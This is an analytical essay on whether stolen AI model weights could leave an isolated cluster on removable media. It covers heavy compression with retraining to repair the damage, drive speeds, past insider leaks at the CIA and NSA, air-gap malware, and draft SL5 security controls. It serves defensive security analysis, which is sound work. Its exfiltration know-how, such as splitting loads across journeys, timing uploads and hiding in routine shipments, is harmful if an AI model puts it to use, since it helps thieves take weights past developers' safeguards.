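Brown and colleagues, citing RAND, write that a model's effective size, meaning the least a thief would have to take, is very uncertain because developers commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size.

Ordinary file compression, such as ZIP, shrinks model weights only modestly, because it has to restore every bit and the finer digits of trained weights look almost random. Larger savings require discarding information, for example by rounding the weights or deleting whole experts. The smallest version of Qwen3.8 on vLLM's list is a 1.14 TB, 4-bit copy with some experts pruned. The "25" in its name suggests that about a quarter were removed. vLLM gives no test scores for this version, but its existence suggests that a thief may not need every weight.

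How far the weights can be compressed depends on how much damage the thief will accept and how much he can repair afterwards. An engineer who compresses a model for everyday service wants it to run quickly while compressed, but a thief can take home a badly damaged copy and spend weeks repairing it, as long as the repair costs far less than training a new model.

### What Brown and colleagues measured

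Their experiments tested this second situation. They compressed two small open models much more than is normal, decompressed them, and then trained them further to repair the damage. They trained Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on another 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the 7 trillion used in its original training. They used only 50 million tokens for Qwen2-7B.

They scored the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. They also measured the model's loss on ordinary web text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

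| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| | random weights, same retraining | 25.6 | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 3.22 |
| | random weights, same retraining | 27.4 | 6.0 |

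(The paper labels the smallest copies "low compression", but its text makes the order clear.)

The best result is Qwen2-1.5B at 1.15 bits, which shrank from about 3 GB to roughly 215 MB and lost 1.6 points on MMLU. In the control, a model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy.

The MMLU score understates the damage to this copy, though. Its loss on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69. Because loss is a logarithm, the repaired model gave the correct next token about a third less probability, on average, than the original did. Someone stealing a frontier model in 2026 would want it for long programming or research tasks, where small errors can build up, and neither MMLU nor loss on web text tests for that.

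Qwen2-7B did worse than the smaller model despite keeping more bits per weight. At 2.26 bits, its score fell 9.3 points, from 70.5 to 61.2. It also received only a twentieth as much retraining, so we can't tell whether larger models are harder to repair after compression or this one needed more retraining.

The new method helped mainly when compression was most extreme. On Qwen2-7B at 3.01 bits, it scored 65.5, while AQLM, an existing technique designed for models in everyday use, scored 65.6. At 1.5 bits, the new method scored 48.5 and AQLM scored 34.0, though both were still far below the original model.

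### The 0.1-bit result

The most striking figure in the study is 0.1 bits per parameter for Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Compression to that level would shrink the model by a factor of 160, from 140 GB to less than 1 GB. The figure is based only on weight error, the average squared difference between the original and restored weights. The team lacked the computing resources to run full evaluations on the Llama 3 models, so nobody has shown that a 70-billion-parameter model restored from 0.1 bits per parameter can answer a question.

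Information theory gives some idea of how surprising the result is. If weights were independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve, any method that stored R bits per weight would leave a squared error of at least 2^(−2R) times the weights' variance (a measure of their spread). That minimum is 0.4 per cent of the variance at 4 bits, 20 per cent at 1.15 bits, and 87 per cent at 0.1 bits, where the restored weights would barely resemble the originals.

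Real weights contain patterns, and a good compression method can beat this limit by exploiting them. Brown and colleagues interpret their curves as evidence that larger models have more patterns to exploit. Another possible explanation is that larger networks tend to have smaller individual weights, and errors in small numbers are small in absolute terms even when most of the information is lost. Only testing the restored model would show which explanation is right.

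The results for smaller models are mixed. For the Pythia family, a set of open research models, the point where quality starts to drop sharply is given as around 0.1 bits in the main text, but as 0.5 to 0.6 bits in the caption for the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

### Sixteen to a hundred times, but starting from where?

The study's abstract claims "16× to 100× compression with minimal trade-offs". The lower figure slightly exaggerates the best measured result, a reduction from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, or a factor of 13.9. The smallest copy with an MMLU score, at 0.58 bits, is about 28 times smaller than the original and lost 8.1 points. 100× compression would mean 0.16 bits per parameter, and the study reports no knowledge score near that level.

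A larger problem for anyone applying these factors to current models is that they count from 16 bits. Kimi K3 already averages about 4.5 bits as published. Going from there to 1.15 bits would shrink it by a factor of four:

2.8 trillion × 1.15 ÷ 8 = 0.4 TB

The table applies each compression level in the study to the parameters of Kimi K3. Dividing the 1.56 TB download by 100, which would give 16 GB, counts some savings twice because the download is already compressed.

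| Bits per parameter | Size of Kimi K3 | Evidence that a model survives this |
|---|---|---|
| about 4.5 | 1.56 TB | Moonshot publishes and tests it in this form |
| 2.26 | 0.79 TB | Qwen2-7B lost 9.3 points on MMLU |
| 1.15 | 0.40 TB | Qwen2-1.5B lost 1.6 points on MMLU |
| 0.58 | 0.20 TB | Qwen2-1.5B lost 8.1 points on MMLU |
| 0.1 | 35 GB | Weight error on Llama-3-70B only |

Every row after the first assumes that the small-model results carry over, which nobody has shown. Kimi K3 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as Qwen2-1.5B and, unlike the smaller model, divides them among experts. Moonshot also trained it to work with 4-bit weights, which may leave less redundancy for further compression to remove. On the other hand, Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models may be easier to compress, and a well-funded thief could afford to use more than a billion tokens to repair the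 compressed model.

A thief would also have to compress the weights before taking them out. The team acknowledges that its estimates ignore the computing this would require on the victim's machines, which a defender might detect. It considers theft over a network by an outsider and explicitly excludes an insider who copies weights to a USB drive, so the promised reduction "from months to days" applies to slow network channels. Compression would also shrink the files copied to a drive, but a thief with a large enough drive may have little reason to bother.

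Developers could try to make their weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty on the patterns that compression exploits, but this increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10 per cent. A 10 per cent increase would add just 40 GB to a 0.4 TB copy of Kimi K3. They also tested a defence that periodically changes the numerical form of the weights without affecting the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder. They considered a hidden watermark in the weights more promising than either defence, but a watermark helps to trace a stolen copy and does not make it larger.

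### Thousands of times larger than what?

ProjectSauron's hidden partition held several hundred megabytes. Taking 500 MB as a round figure, Kimi K3 as published is about 3,100 times as large, so the "thousands of times" comparison in step 2 is right for one trip of one drive. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the model would be about 800 times as large as the partition, and at the untested 0.1 bits, 70 times.

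The ratio could be much smaller if the model is compared with what a whole operation could move. Weekly trips over ProjectSauron's active years would have moved a hypothetical total of 125 GB. Kimi K3 as published is 12 times that size, and a 0.4 TB copy would be about three times. A model thousands of times too big for one hidden partition may therefore be only about ten times too big for five years of weekly trips.

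## What drives can hold and what people have carried out on them

Drives could hold far more than past malware moved, even when that malware was new. The hardware therefore never imposed the limit stated in step 3 of the size argument, that the most that can leave on removable media is close to what past malware moved. When ProjectSauron was hiding several hundred megabytes at the end of a drive, ordinary 16 GB office sticks could hold about 32 times as much. Kingston announced a 1 TB stick in January 2013, less than two years into ProjectSauron's known activity.

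### Capacities and writing speeds

The table gives manufacturers' figures for products announced by the end of 2025 and the time each would take to write Kimi K3's 1.56 TB at its stated speed.

| Medium | Example | Capacity | Stated write speed | Time for 1.56 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB stick | Kingston DataTraveler Max | 1 TB | up to 900 MB/s | 29 minutes, on two sticks |
| Memory card | SDXC card with the V30 mark | up to 2 TB | at least 30 MB/s | 14.4 hours or less |
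| Portable solid-state drive | Samsung T9 | 4 TB | up to 2,000 MB/s | 13 minutes |
| Data-centre solid-state drive | Solidigm D5-P5336 | 122.88 TB | about 3,000 MB/s | 9 minutes |
| Data-centre hard disk | Seagate Exos M | 30 TB | up to 275 MB/s | 1.6 hours |
| Tape | LTO-10 cartridge | 30 TB | 400 MB/s | 65 minutes |

The portable drive fits in a shirt pocket and could hold two copies of Kimi K3. The Solidigm drive could hold 78 copies, and in July 2025 Kioxia announced a drive with twice that capacity. Tape makers also advertise a larger "compressed" capacity, 75 TB for LTO-10, but this assumes the data shrink by more than half, and model weights don't compress that much.

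The media in the last three rows are less convenient for a thief. The data-centre solid-state drives plug into a slot in a server, and a tape cartridge needs a tape drive that costs thousands of dollars. But these items are normal in a data centre, where technicians replace failed disks, and many organisations send backup tapes off site. A policy that covers only USB ports would therefore miss the media with the most capacity.

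The speeds in the table are peaks, except for the memory card's V30 rating, which is a guaranteed minimum. Many flash drives write incoming data to a small, fast area first and slow down when it fills up. They also slow down when they get hot. A hypothetical drive that writes the first 200 GB at 1 GB/s and the rest at 150 MB/s would take 2.6 hours to write 1.56 TB, about six times as long as it would at 1 GB/s throughout. A fast drive plugged into an older, slower port is also limited to the port's speed.

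Three sustained speeds cover most of the practical range:

- At 35 MB/s, roughly what an old USB 2.0 port achieves, 1.56 TB takes 12.4 hours.
- At 100 MB/s, which is realistic for a cheaper flash drive or an older portable hard disk, it takes 4.3 hours.
- At 1 GB/s, which a good portable solid-state drive can keep up for at least part of the job, it takes 26 minutes.

Copying therefore takes from less than an hour to a whole night. Heavy compression might reduce the copy to 0.4 TB, if it worked on a model this large. At the same three speeds, that copy would take 3.2 hours, 1.1 hours and under seven minutes.

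### Eighty terabytes in four suitcases

People in the AI industry already move data in these quantities by hand. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), in the *Wall Street Journal*, describes one such trip. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The engineers' employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre because American export controls made such chips hard to get in China.

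The company chose drives for speed. Sending that much data over the internet could have taken months, according to Huang and Lin. That is plausible for a modest connection, since 80 TB takes 74 days to send at 100 megabits per second. If the journey took 24 hours door to door, the suitcases moved data at an average of over 900 MB per second, not counting the time to fill and empty the drives.

Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks before the flight optimising the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew that big changes would be difficult once the data had left the country. They had used the same data centre the previous July, when they packed all the drives into one piece of luggage. In 2025 they split the drives among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs.

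They went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. The article does not include the model's size or the medium they used to carry the results. If 300 GB of the results were weights at 16 bits each, the model would have had 150 billion parameters, which is small compared with the largest open models of 2026.

Some outlets overstated the shipment's size by a factor of 60. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* reported 80 TB per drive, for a total of 4.8 petabytes (4,800 TB). No hard disk on sale at the time held 80 TB. The *Journal*'s figures average 1.3 TB per drive, an ordinary size. The mistake seems to have spread, because the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists a TechRadar headline about "massive petabyte data transfers".

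The company was carrying its own data to servers it had rented, and the data centre was expecting the engineers, so nothing was stolen. The open legal question concerned export controls. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) quoted the Malaysian trade ministry as saying it was checking whether anyone had broken a domestic law, and noted that servers with such chips were not controlled goods there. As evidence about weight theft, the case shows only that four people can carry data about 50 times the size of Kimi K3 on a commercial flight, using drives of ordinary capacity. It doesn't show whether they could have filled those drives inside a building where somebody was trying to stop them.

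### The CIA's hacking tools

The best documented case is a theft from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which builds tools for breaking into computers. WikiLeaks began publishing material about those tools in March 2017 under the name Vault 7.

The thief was Joshua Schulte, a developer at the centre. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison* describes the theft. After a dispute with a colleague, his managers moved him to another branch in March 2016. The next month he used his administrator rights to regain control of a project he had lost. The centre noticed, warned him, and removed all the developers' administrator rights. But Schulte had already opened a secret administrator session on one of the servers. On 20 April, after the other developers had left the office, he used it to break into the backups and copy the complete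 archives of the centre's tool development. He then restored the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer, and by 5 May he had wiped its internal drives.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that he took "at least 180 gigabytes to as much as 34 terabytes", equivalent to between a ninth of Kimi K3 and nearly 22 copies of it. The task force could not be more precise because monitoring of users' activity was not required on the development network, DevLAN.

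emptywheel's *The FBI Downloaded CIA's Hacking Tools Using Starbuck's WiFi* (2020) reproduces testimony from the first trial, in 2020, that the compressed Vault 7 files on the WikiLeaks site came to about 1.4 GB and took around an hour to download in a coffee shop. That size is less than 1 per cent of even the task force's lowest estimate, although the files would be larger unpacked and the figure excludes a smaller second release, Vault 8. The size of a leak is therefore a poor guide to how much was stolen.

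The second figure, 1 TB, is less certain. The emptywheel blog infers it from Schulte's Google searches at the time. A passage in Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* similarly says the trial showed him trying to make sure 1 TB of data transferred properly, though it dates this to May 2017, a year after the theft. A terabyte is well within the official range, but neither account gives a measurement of the data taken.

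The public record does not show what he carried it on. Schulte represented himself at his 2022 retrial. According to Courthouse News' *Espionage retrial of accused 'Vault 7' leaker moves to jury deliberations*, he argued that the backups must have left on some device, that his workstation's logs showed none connected, and that prosecutors had never said which device they had in mind. A prosecutor compared him to a burglar who makes himself a key to the vault and then deletes the security footage. The jury convicted him. The passage on Schneier on Security mentions evidence that he had put CDs and thumb drives from outside into his CIA workstation, which suggests but does not establish that the archives left on them. Since the servers were offline and the files turned up on his home computer, some physical medium is by far the most likely explanation.

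The task force found "no effective removable media controls" on DevLAN. Users shared administrator passwords, old data remained available to them indefinitely, and the centre had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another. The network still met every agency requirement in force at the time. The CIA learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it almost a year later. The task force concluded that if a foreign state had received the files and not published them, the agency might still not know about the loss.

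That remark is relevant to anyone guarding model weights, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet. It also affects how reliable the record of insider theft is, since that record consists mostly of cases where people published what they took or were caught with it.

These findings became public only in 2020. Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department after the document had been used as evidence in a court case earlier that year, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Press reports that June, including Roll Call's *CIA suffered historic data loss from lax cybersecurity, report says* (2020), gave the range and the task force's conversion of it into 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages of Microsoft Word.

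### Harold Martin's fifty terabytes

Unlike Schulte, who copied his archives in an evening, Harold Martin stole material and took it home from the late 1990s to August 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. Martin worked for at least seven companies as a contractor to several government agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). FBI agents arrested him at his home in Maryland on 27 August 2016.

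The well-known figure of 50 TB comes from the *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), in which U.S. prosecutors argued that Martin should stay in jail until his trial. They wrote that investigators had seized dozens of computers and storage devices holding, "conservatively, fifty terabytes of information", along with six bankers' boxes of paper. The devices included external hard drives, optical discs and USB sticks.

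So the 50 TB is everything on the devices held by a man who worked in computing and was studying for a doctorate in information security. According to the same filing, the authorities still had to review the data to find out where it came from and how secret it was. Prosecutors expected much of it to be national defence information but gave no figure, and the 2019 announcement of his sentence doesn't include a volume. News reports tended to treat the whole total as stolen or classified. Dark Reading's headline was *NSA Contractor Over 20 Years Stole More Than 50 Terabytes*, and CyberScoop's *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for theft of government info* described "up to 50 terabytes of classified government documents".

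Page counts don't help compare the two cases either, because the prosecutors in Martin's case estimated 10,000 pages per gigabyte, while the CIA's conversion works out to about 64,000.

Whatever the true volume, Martin's case is good evidence that an insider can carry material out repeatedly. He admitted regularly taking documents and digital files over many years. Investigators found marked documents lying openly in his home office and in the back seat and boot of his car. In a letter to his co-workers, apparently written in 2007, he complained that they were "missing most of the basics in security practice". The U.S. government conceded that, as a trusted insider, he had defeated "myriad, expensive controls".

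The filing does not cover how he came to the FBI's attention. Politico reported in January 2019 that the tip came from Kaspersky, the company that exposed ProjectSauron. Two of its researchers had received strange messages from a Twitter account, which the company traced to Martin and reported to the NSA. If the report is right, Martin carried out drives and papers for two decades without being caught in the act.

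### Manning and Snowden

The two most famous leakers of the period probably took much less data than the upper estimates for Schulte and Martin. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied files from a classified network in the first months of 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks. The files included several hundred thousand military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 American diplomatic cables, which caused a diplomatic crisis. She used rewritable CDs, at least one of them labelled as a Lady Gaga album, and a memory card. The *Guardian*, which received the cables on a memory stick, put them at 1.6 GB of text, about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.

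No security system flagged the copying. Manning described it in online chats to Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who told the authorities. In the same chats, she attributed her success partly to weak logging and physical security. The Pentagon responded by restricting removable media on its classified network, and in 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes against insider threats.

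Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, collected documents in Hawaii from mid-2012 until he left for Hong Kong in May 2013. The House intelligence committee later estimated that he took about 1.5 million, which he disputes, and nobody has published a reliable figure in bytes. In his memoir, he says he carried the files out on tiny memory cards and complains that they filled slowly. The public learned of the theft when newspapers began printing the documents. In October 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had not yet installed its newest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site because the site had too little bandwidth to run it.

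The agencies were slow to act everywhere on these well-publicised warnings. The CIA's task force admits that the agency "moved too slowly" to adopt safeguards it knew were necessary after breaches elsewhere in government. Schulte exploited the lack of those safeguards in 2016, six years after Manning, and Martin was still taking documents home that summer.

### Whether size got in anyone's way

The four cases differ in almost everything except how they came to light.

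| Case | What left | Period | Volume, and what the figure counts | Media | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte | Archives of CIA hacking tools | April 2016 | 180 GB to 34 TB; official estimate of the theft | Not established | WikiLeaks published |
| Martin | Classified documents, on paper and in digital form | Late 1990s to August 2016 | At least 50 TB; everything seized, stolen or not | Hard drives, optical discs and USB sticks among the seized items | A tip from Kaspersky, according to Politico |
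| Manning | Diplomatic cables and war reports | Early 2010 | 1.6 GB; the cables alone | CDs and a memory card | A confidant told the authorities |
| Snowden | About 1.5 million documents, by a disputed official count | 2012 to 2013 | No reliable figure | Memory cards, by his own account | Newspapers published |

In each of these thefts, the first alarm came from outside the organisation, not from a device that detected a large copy. This is partly a selection effect, since an employee caught at the door with a full drive rarely makes the news. The cases also don't show that monitoring fails, because DevLAN, the place with the best public post-mortem, had hardly any monitoring to test.

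These cases don't prove that an insider has ever carried out a terabyte of secrets in one go. The low end of the CIA's estimate is 180 GB, the 1 TB figure is inferred, and Martin's total mixes stolen files with everything else he owned. But the cases do show that people can carry out far more data than air-gap malware does. Even 180 GB is 360 times the size of a 500 MB hidden partition.

There is one piece of official evidence that size helped protect data from theft. The CIA kept the final versions of its tools and their source code in a separate part of DevLAN, the Gold folder, which held several terabytes. The CIA's task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder. It reasoned that Gold was better protected, that its size "made it harder to export", and that WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools from another part of the network even though Gold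 had newer ones that were easier to use.

This supports a modest form of the size argument, though it is hard to say how strongly. The judgement concerns what WikiLeaks possessed, which may be less than what Schulte took, and the estimate of up to 34 TB is easily large enough to include Gold. The folder was also better protected, so we can't tell how much its size helped keep it safe. The obstacle may have been time. At 100 MB/s, 3 TB takes more than eight hours to copy, and a thief who has to wait for his colleagues to go home may not have that long before they come back. Capacity can hardly have been the obstacle, because shops were selling 8 TB hard disks by 2016.

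## Whether malware could take a whole model out on removable media

A portable drive can hold all 1.56 TB of Kimi K3, and the CIA thinks one man took at least 180 GB from its hacking centre. Neither fact shows that malware could steal a whole model, because malware depends on which drive someone plugs in and when. The last step of the size argument, that nobody can take a whole model out of an isolated cluster this way, depends on several conditions, and drive capacity is only part of one of them.

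### Five conditions

Suppose malware is already running somewhere on the isolated network. A whole model leaves on an employee's drive only if all of the following hold:

- The malware can reach the weights in readable form from a machine that accepts removable media.
- The drive has enough free space and stays connected long enough.
- The carrier notices nothing odd about it.
- The data have a way onward from the outside computer to the thief.
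- Nobody detects the theft before it is complete.

None of the malware families discussed so far is reported to have taken a model's weights. Most of them date from before there were models worth stealing, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that malware couldn't do it.

The last condition may be slightly too strict. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than all of it. That is surely true of half a model, but the pruned version of Qwen3.8 suggests that a thief interrupted near the end of the copying might have something he could repair.

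### From 78,000 pieces to one journey

GoldenJackal's later collector normally limits files to 20 MB. Kimi K3 would make 78,000 pieces of that size, and one drive could carry them all. The number of pieces matters only if moving each one takes extra time or effort, as it would by email. At one message a minute, day and night, sending them would take 54 days.

The amount of data carried per journey matters much more. At 500 MB, a round figure for ProjectSauron's hidden partition, moving the model would take about 3,100 journeys, or 60 years for one drive that leaves once a week. Sixty drives leaving every week could finish in a year, but the malware would have to track which pieces had left on which drive, and it could confirm that a piece had arrived only if another drive carried a confirmation back. The developer could also replace the model within that year.

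A 2 TB drive could carry the whole model out in one trip, but copying the model takes between 26 minutes and half a day at the speeds that drives and ports sustain. An employee fetching a log file may leave after ten minutes. The table shows how much data malware could write in that time.

| Load per journey | What limits it | Journeys for 1.56 TB | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MB | Size of the hidden partition | 3,120 | 60 years |
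| 21 GB | Ten minutes at 35 MB/s | 75 | 17 months |
| 60 GB | Ten minutes at 100 MB/s | 26 | 6 months |
| 600 GB | Ten minutes at 1 GB/s | 3 | 3 weeks |
| 1.56 TB | Size of the model, on a 2 TB drive | 1 | A single journey |

The middle rows weaken the size argument. A load of 60 GB is 120 times what ProjectSauron hid, but it takes up only 6 per cent of a 1 TB drive. Half a year is not long for a spying operation. If the model could be compressed to 0.4 TB and still work, which nobody has shown for one this large, seven such trips would be enough.

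More journeys mean more chances of being caught. For theft over a network, Brown and colleagues give the probability of success as

(1 − p)^T

where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days. The same formula works for journeys. If each of 3,120 journeys carried a risk of only 0.1 per cent, the thief would finish about 4 per cent of the time. With 26 journeys at 1 per cent each he would finish 77 per cent of the time, and with one journey at even odds, half the time. These risks are invented for illustration, and the formula treats every journey as independent, although a single look through old records could expose all of them at once. Still, a thief would have to be very likely to be caught on a single large journey before thousands of tiny ones became the better bet.

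### The upload on the connected side

When the drive reaches an ordinary office computer, the malware still has to send the data to the thief. At 100 megabits per second, uploading 1.56 TB takes about 35 hours if nothing else uses the line. Encoding the data as text, as one of GoldenJackal's tools did, would increase that to 46 hours. If the malware used only a tenth of the line to avoid attention, the upload would take two weeks.

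The drive would have to stay plugged in all that time unless the computer had 1.56 TB of free disk space for a copy, and many office laptops have less total storage than that. The upload is therefore a serious obstacle to moving the model in one load. Upload time hardly matters for small loads, since 500 MB takes 40 seconds to send and 60 GB takes 80 minutes.

An uncompressed upload takes 35 hours, which may not be long enough to keep the weights secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which discusses upload limits in passing, says that weights somebody could steal in ten hours would clearly not be secure enough, but it does not say what length of time would be. A 0.4 TB copy would take 8.9 hours, less than the paper's ten-hour example. Even the full 35 hours fit between Friday evening and Sunday morning, when few people are watching an office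 connection.

All of this drops away if an accomplice on site collects the drive, as seems to have happened in a minority of ESET's cases.

### What has to cross the boundary

Whether a terabyte on a drive looks strange depends on what else goes in and out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft design for AI sites meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It comes from a task force that wants developers to have this option by 2028 or 2029. The design puts training and internal use of the models on an air-gapped network, which may link several buildings over encrypted lines. Within that network, smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves hold the most capable models and run only approved, signed code.

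Training data and software have to come in from outside. Under the draft, outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools screen it for material meant to corrupt or manipulate a model and people review what the tools flag. The amount of data can be very large. Qwen2's 7 trillion training tokens come to 28 TB at roughly four bytes of text per token, about 18 times the size of Kimi K3's weights.

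Finished models also enter air-gapped sites that use them without training them. A commentary in Intelligence Community News lists open-source software packages and model weights among four kinds of material that now cross air gaps. Classified sites can't call a model over the internet, so they bring in an open one as a file.

OpenAI has already used removable media to move at least one closed frontier model. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported for Vox that an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. According to the passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the briefcases contained the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, for installation on a supercomputer called Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in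 August 2025 that Venado was running o3 on a classified network.

Logs, results and answers from the model have to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping these small, for example by having the enclave strip the model's reasoning from its answers and combine results before sending them. Hardware caps how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media.

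Two kinds of shipment would be that large. The first is a copy of the model being moved to another enclave, since the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. The second is a set of gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, which sites would have to exchange if a developer spread one training run over several of them. The draft mentions daily exchanges on physical media as a speculative example. A full gradient has one number for every parameter, so without compression each day's shipment would be about as large as the model.

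A developer that trains in isolation and sells access over the internet also has to take every model it releases out of isolation. The draft is mainly meant for a different customer, a laboratory whose models do most of its AI research. Such a laboratory gets much of a model's value from internal use and may have little reason to take it out.

### Cover for a thief, or a drive that stands out

A site that ships gradients every day would send out hundreds of drives a year, each big enough for a whole model, so a terabyte on a drive would look ordinary. One extra drive, or one with the wrong contents, would be easy to miss. Encryption makes checking harder because a guard who can't read a drive can't tell encrypted gradients from encrypted weights. Drives that bring in training data are another risk. After copying 28 TB of data off a set of them, staff may well send the drives back to be refilled,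 and supposedly empty drives could hold model weights.

At a site that exports a few megabytes of logs a day, nobody has a routine reason to leave with a terabyte drive. The Los Alamos delivery suggests that even a site that moves whole models may not provide much cover for an unauthorized copy, because the people who arranged armed guards for the briefcases presumably knew how many there were.

The rules in the SL5 draft would also make it rare for an employee to casually carry in a personal USB stick. Most air-gap malware relied on carriers like this. Two authorised people must be present at all times in any area that holds the protected systems. Everyone without the highest clearance, including vendors, needs a continuous escort who has that clearance, and the site logs what they do.

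Which argument is stronger depends mostly on how the cluster trains models. A cluster that trains in one building, for internal use, has few legitimate reasons to send out a terabyte, so the size of the weights helps the defender. Much of that advantage disappears when training spans several sites and couriers carry data between them. Those shipments would give the most cover to the people who handle them. Malware could also exploit the shipments, but only if it could change what someone loaded onto the drives and the thief could get access to a drive before it reached the other enclave.

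### Encrypted weights

A thief who copies encrypted weights without the key has a terabyte of unusable data, so the first condition depends on where decryption happens. Ordinary disk encryption protects a disk that somebody pulls out of a rack. It does much less against malware on a running server, because the server decrypts the files whenever its software reads them. Brown and colleagues start their scenario with an attacker who has already broken into the server and reached unencrypted weights.

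The SL5 draft moves decryption into the accelerators, the chips that do the model's calculations. When encrypted data reach the chip, it blocks the host computer from the relevant memory, decrypts the data, does its work, and encrypts anything sensitive again before the host can read it. Malware on the host could then copy all 1.56 TB to a drive, but the copy would be encrypted and unusable as a model.

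The thief would also need the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, and the Fanny worm's 1 MB of hidden storage could hold more than 30,000 of them. The draft therefore requires the chip to store keys in a separate secure component that the host can't read.

Chips on sale don't yet do everything the design requires. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the host's own processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. Current systems also lack a defence against an attacker who leaks data by combining operations that are each permitted. New hardware features take years to develop, and the draft leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also treats hardware protection of weights as unfinished work, and calls securing them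 against the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

This kind of encryption could therefore completely stop malware on the host from taking the model, even with a huge drive attached, but today's clusters may not use it.

### Data-centre staff

AI developers often run their models in data centers owned by other companies. Those companies' technicians replace disks and repair servers, so they have more physical access to the hardware than most of the developers' own employees.

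Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security standard the company applied to Claude Opus 4. The standard covers theft by corporate espionage teams but not by "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Partners who host the model must have controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including access logs and protection against insiders.

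In late 2025 an outside critic argued that Anthropic was breaking this policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude, and he reasoned that an espionage team at any of them, if backed by a senior executive, would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights from one in use. He thought an attempt was unlikely, with about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would consider one worth the risk in the following year. He objected because Anthropic had promised in the policy to protect against such teams.

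Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the company extended the same protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. A colleague said the scenario had been out of scope since a policy change that May. He had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights. He guessed that others at the cloud companies would find theft difficult, but wasn't confident of it. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, whose design prevents Amazon's staff from logging in and reading customers' data. The critic answered that attackers with free access to hardware have a long record of success, and that a paper from Anthropic recommended protections most data centres didn't yet have.

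For theft on a drive, who counts as an insider matters less than whether someone standing next to the machine can get readable weights out of it. The SL5 draft gives the critic some support on that point, since it also finds that commercial chip security doesn't cover physical attacks. A design like Nitro's should stop a lone technician with a USB stick, but it is less clear that it would stop a well-equipped team with free access to the building.

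The copies in dispute were on cloud servers that customers reach over the internet, but an isolated cluster also needs repairs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes sophisticated insiders among the threats to frontier data centres, and the escort rule in the SL5 draft applies to visiting technicians.

### Carriers, couriers and insiders

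A planted courier falls between an employee who carries a drive unknowingly and an insider who steals the weights himself. Attackers recruit the courier or place them on site to handle the drive, while malware copies the data. The accomplices in ESET's survey seem to have worked this way. A courier must be able to get a drive to the right machine and back, but doesn't need permission to read the weights.

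| Who carries the drive | Journeys for 1.56 TB | Way onward | What is most likely to stop the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting carrier, 500 MB hidden on the drive | About 3,100 | Upload of 40 seconds each time | The years it takes, and detection somewhere along the way |
| Unwitting carrier, large drive with free space | 1 to 75 | 35 hours of upload in all | Short connections, or a carrier who notices |
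| Planted courier | 1 | None needed | An escort or search; no readable weights within the malware's reach |
| Insider | 1 | None needed | A second person who has to approve access; monitoring |

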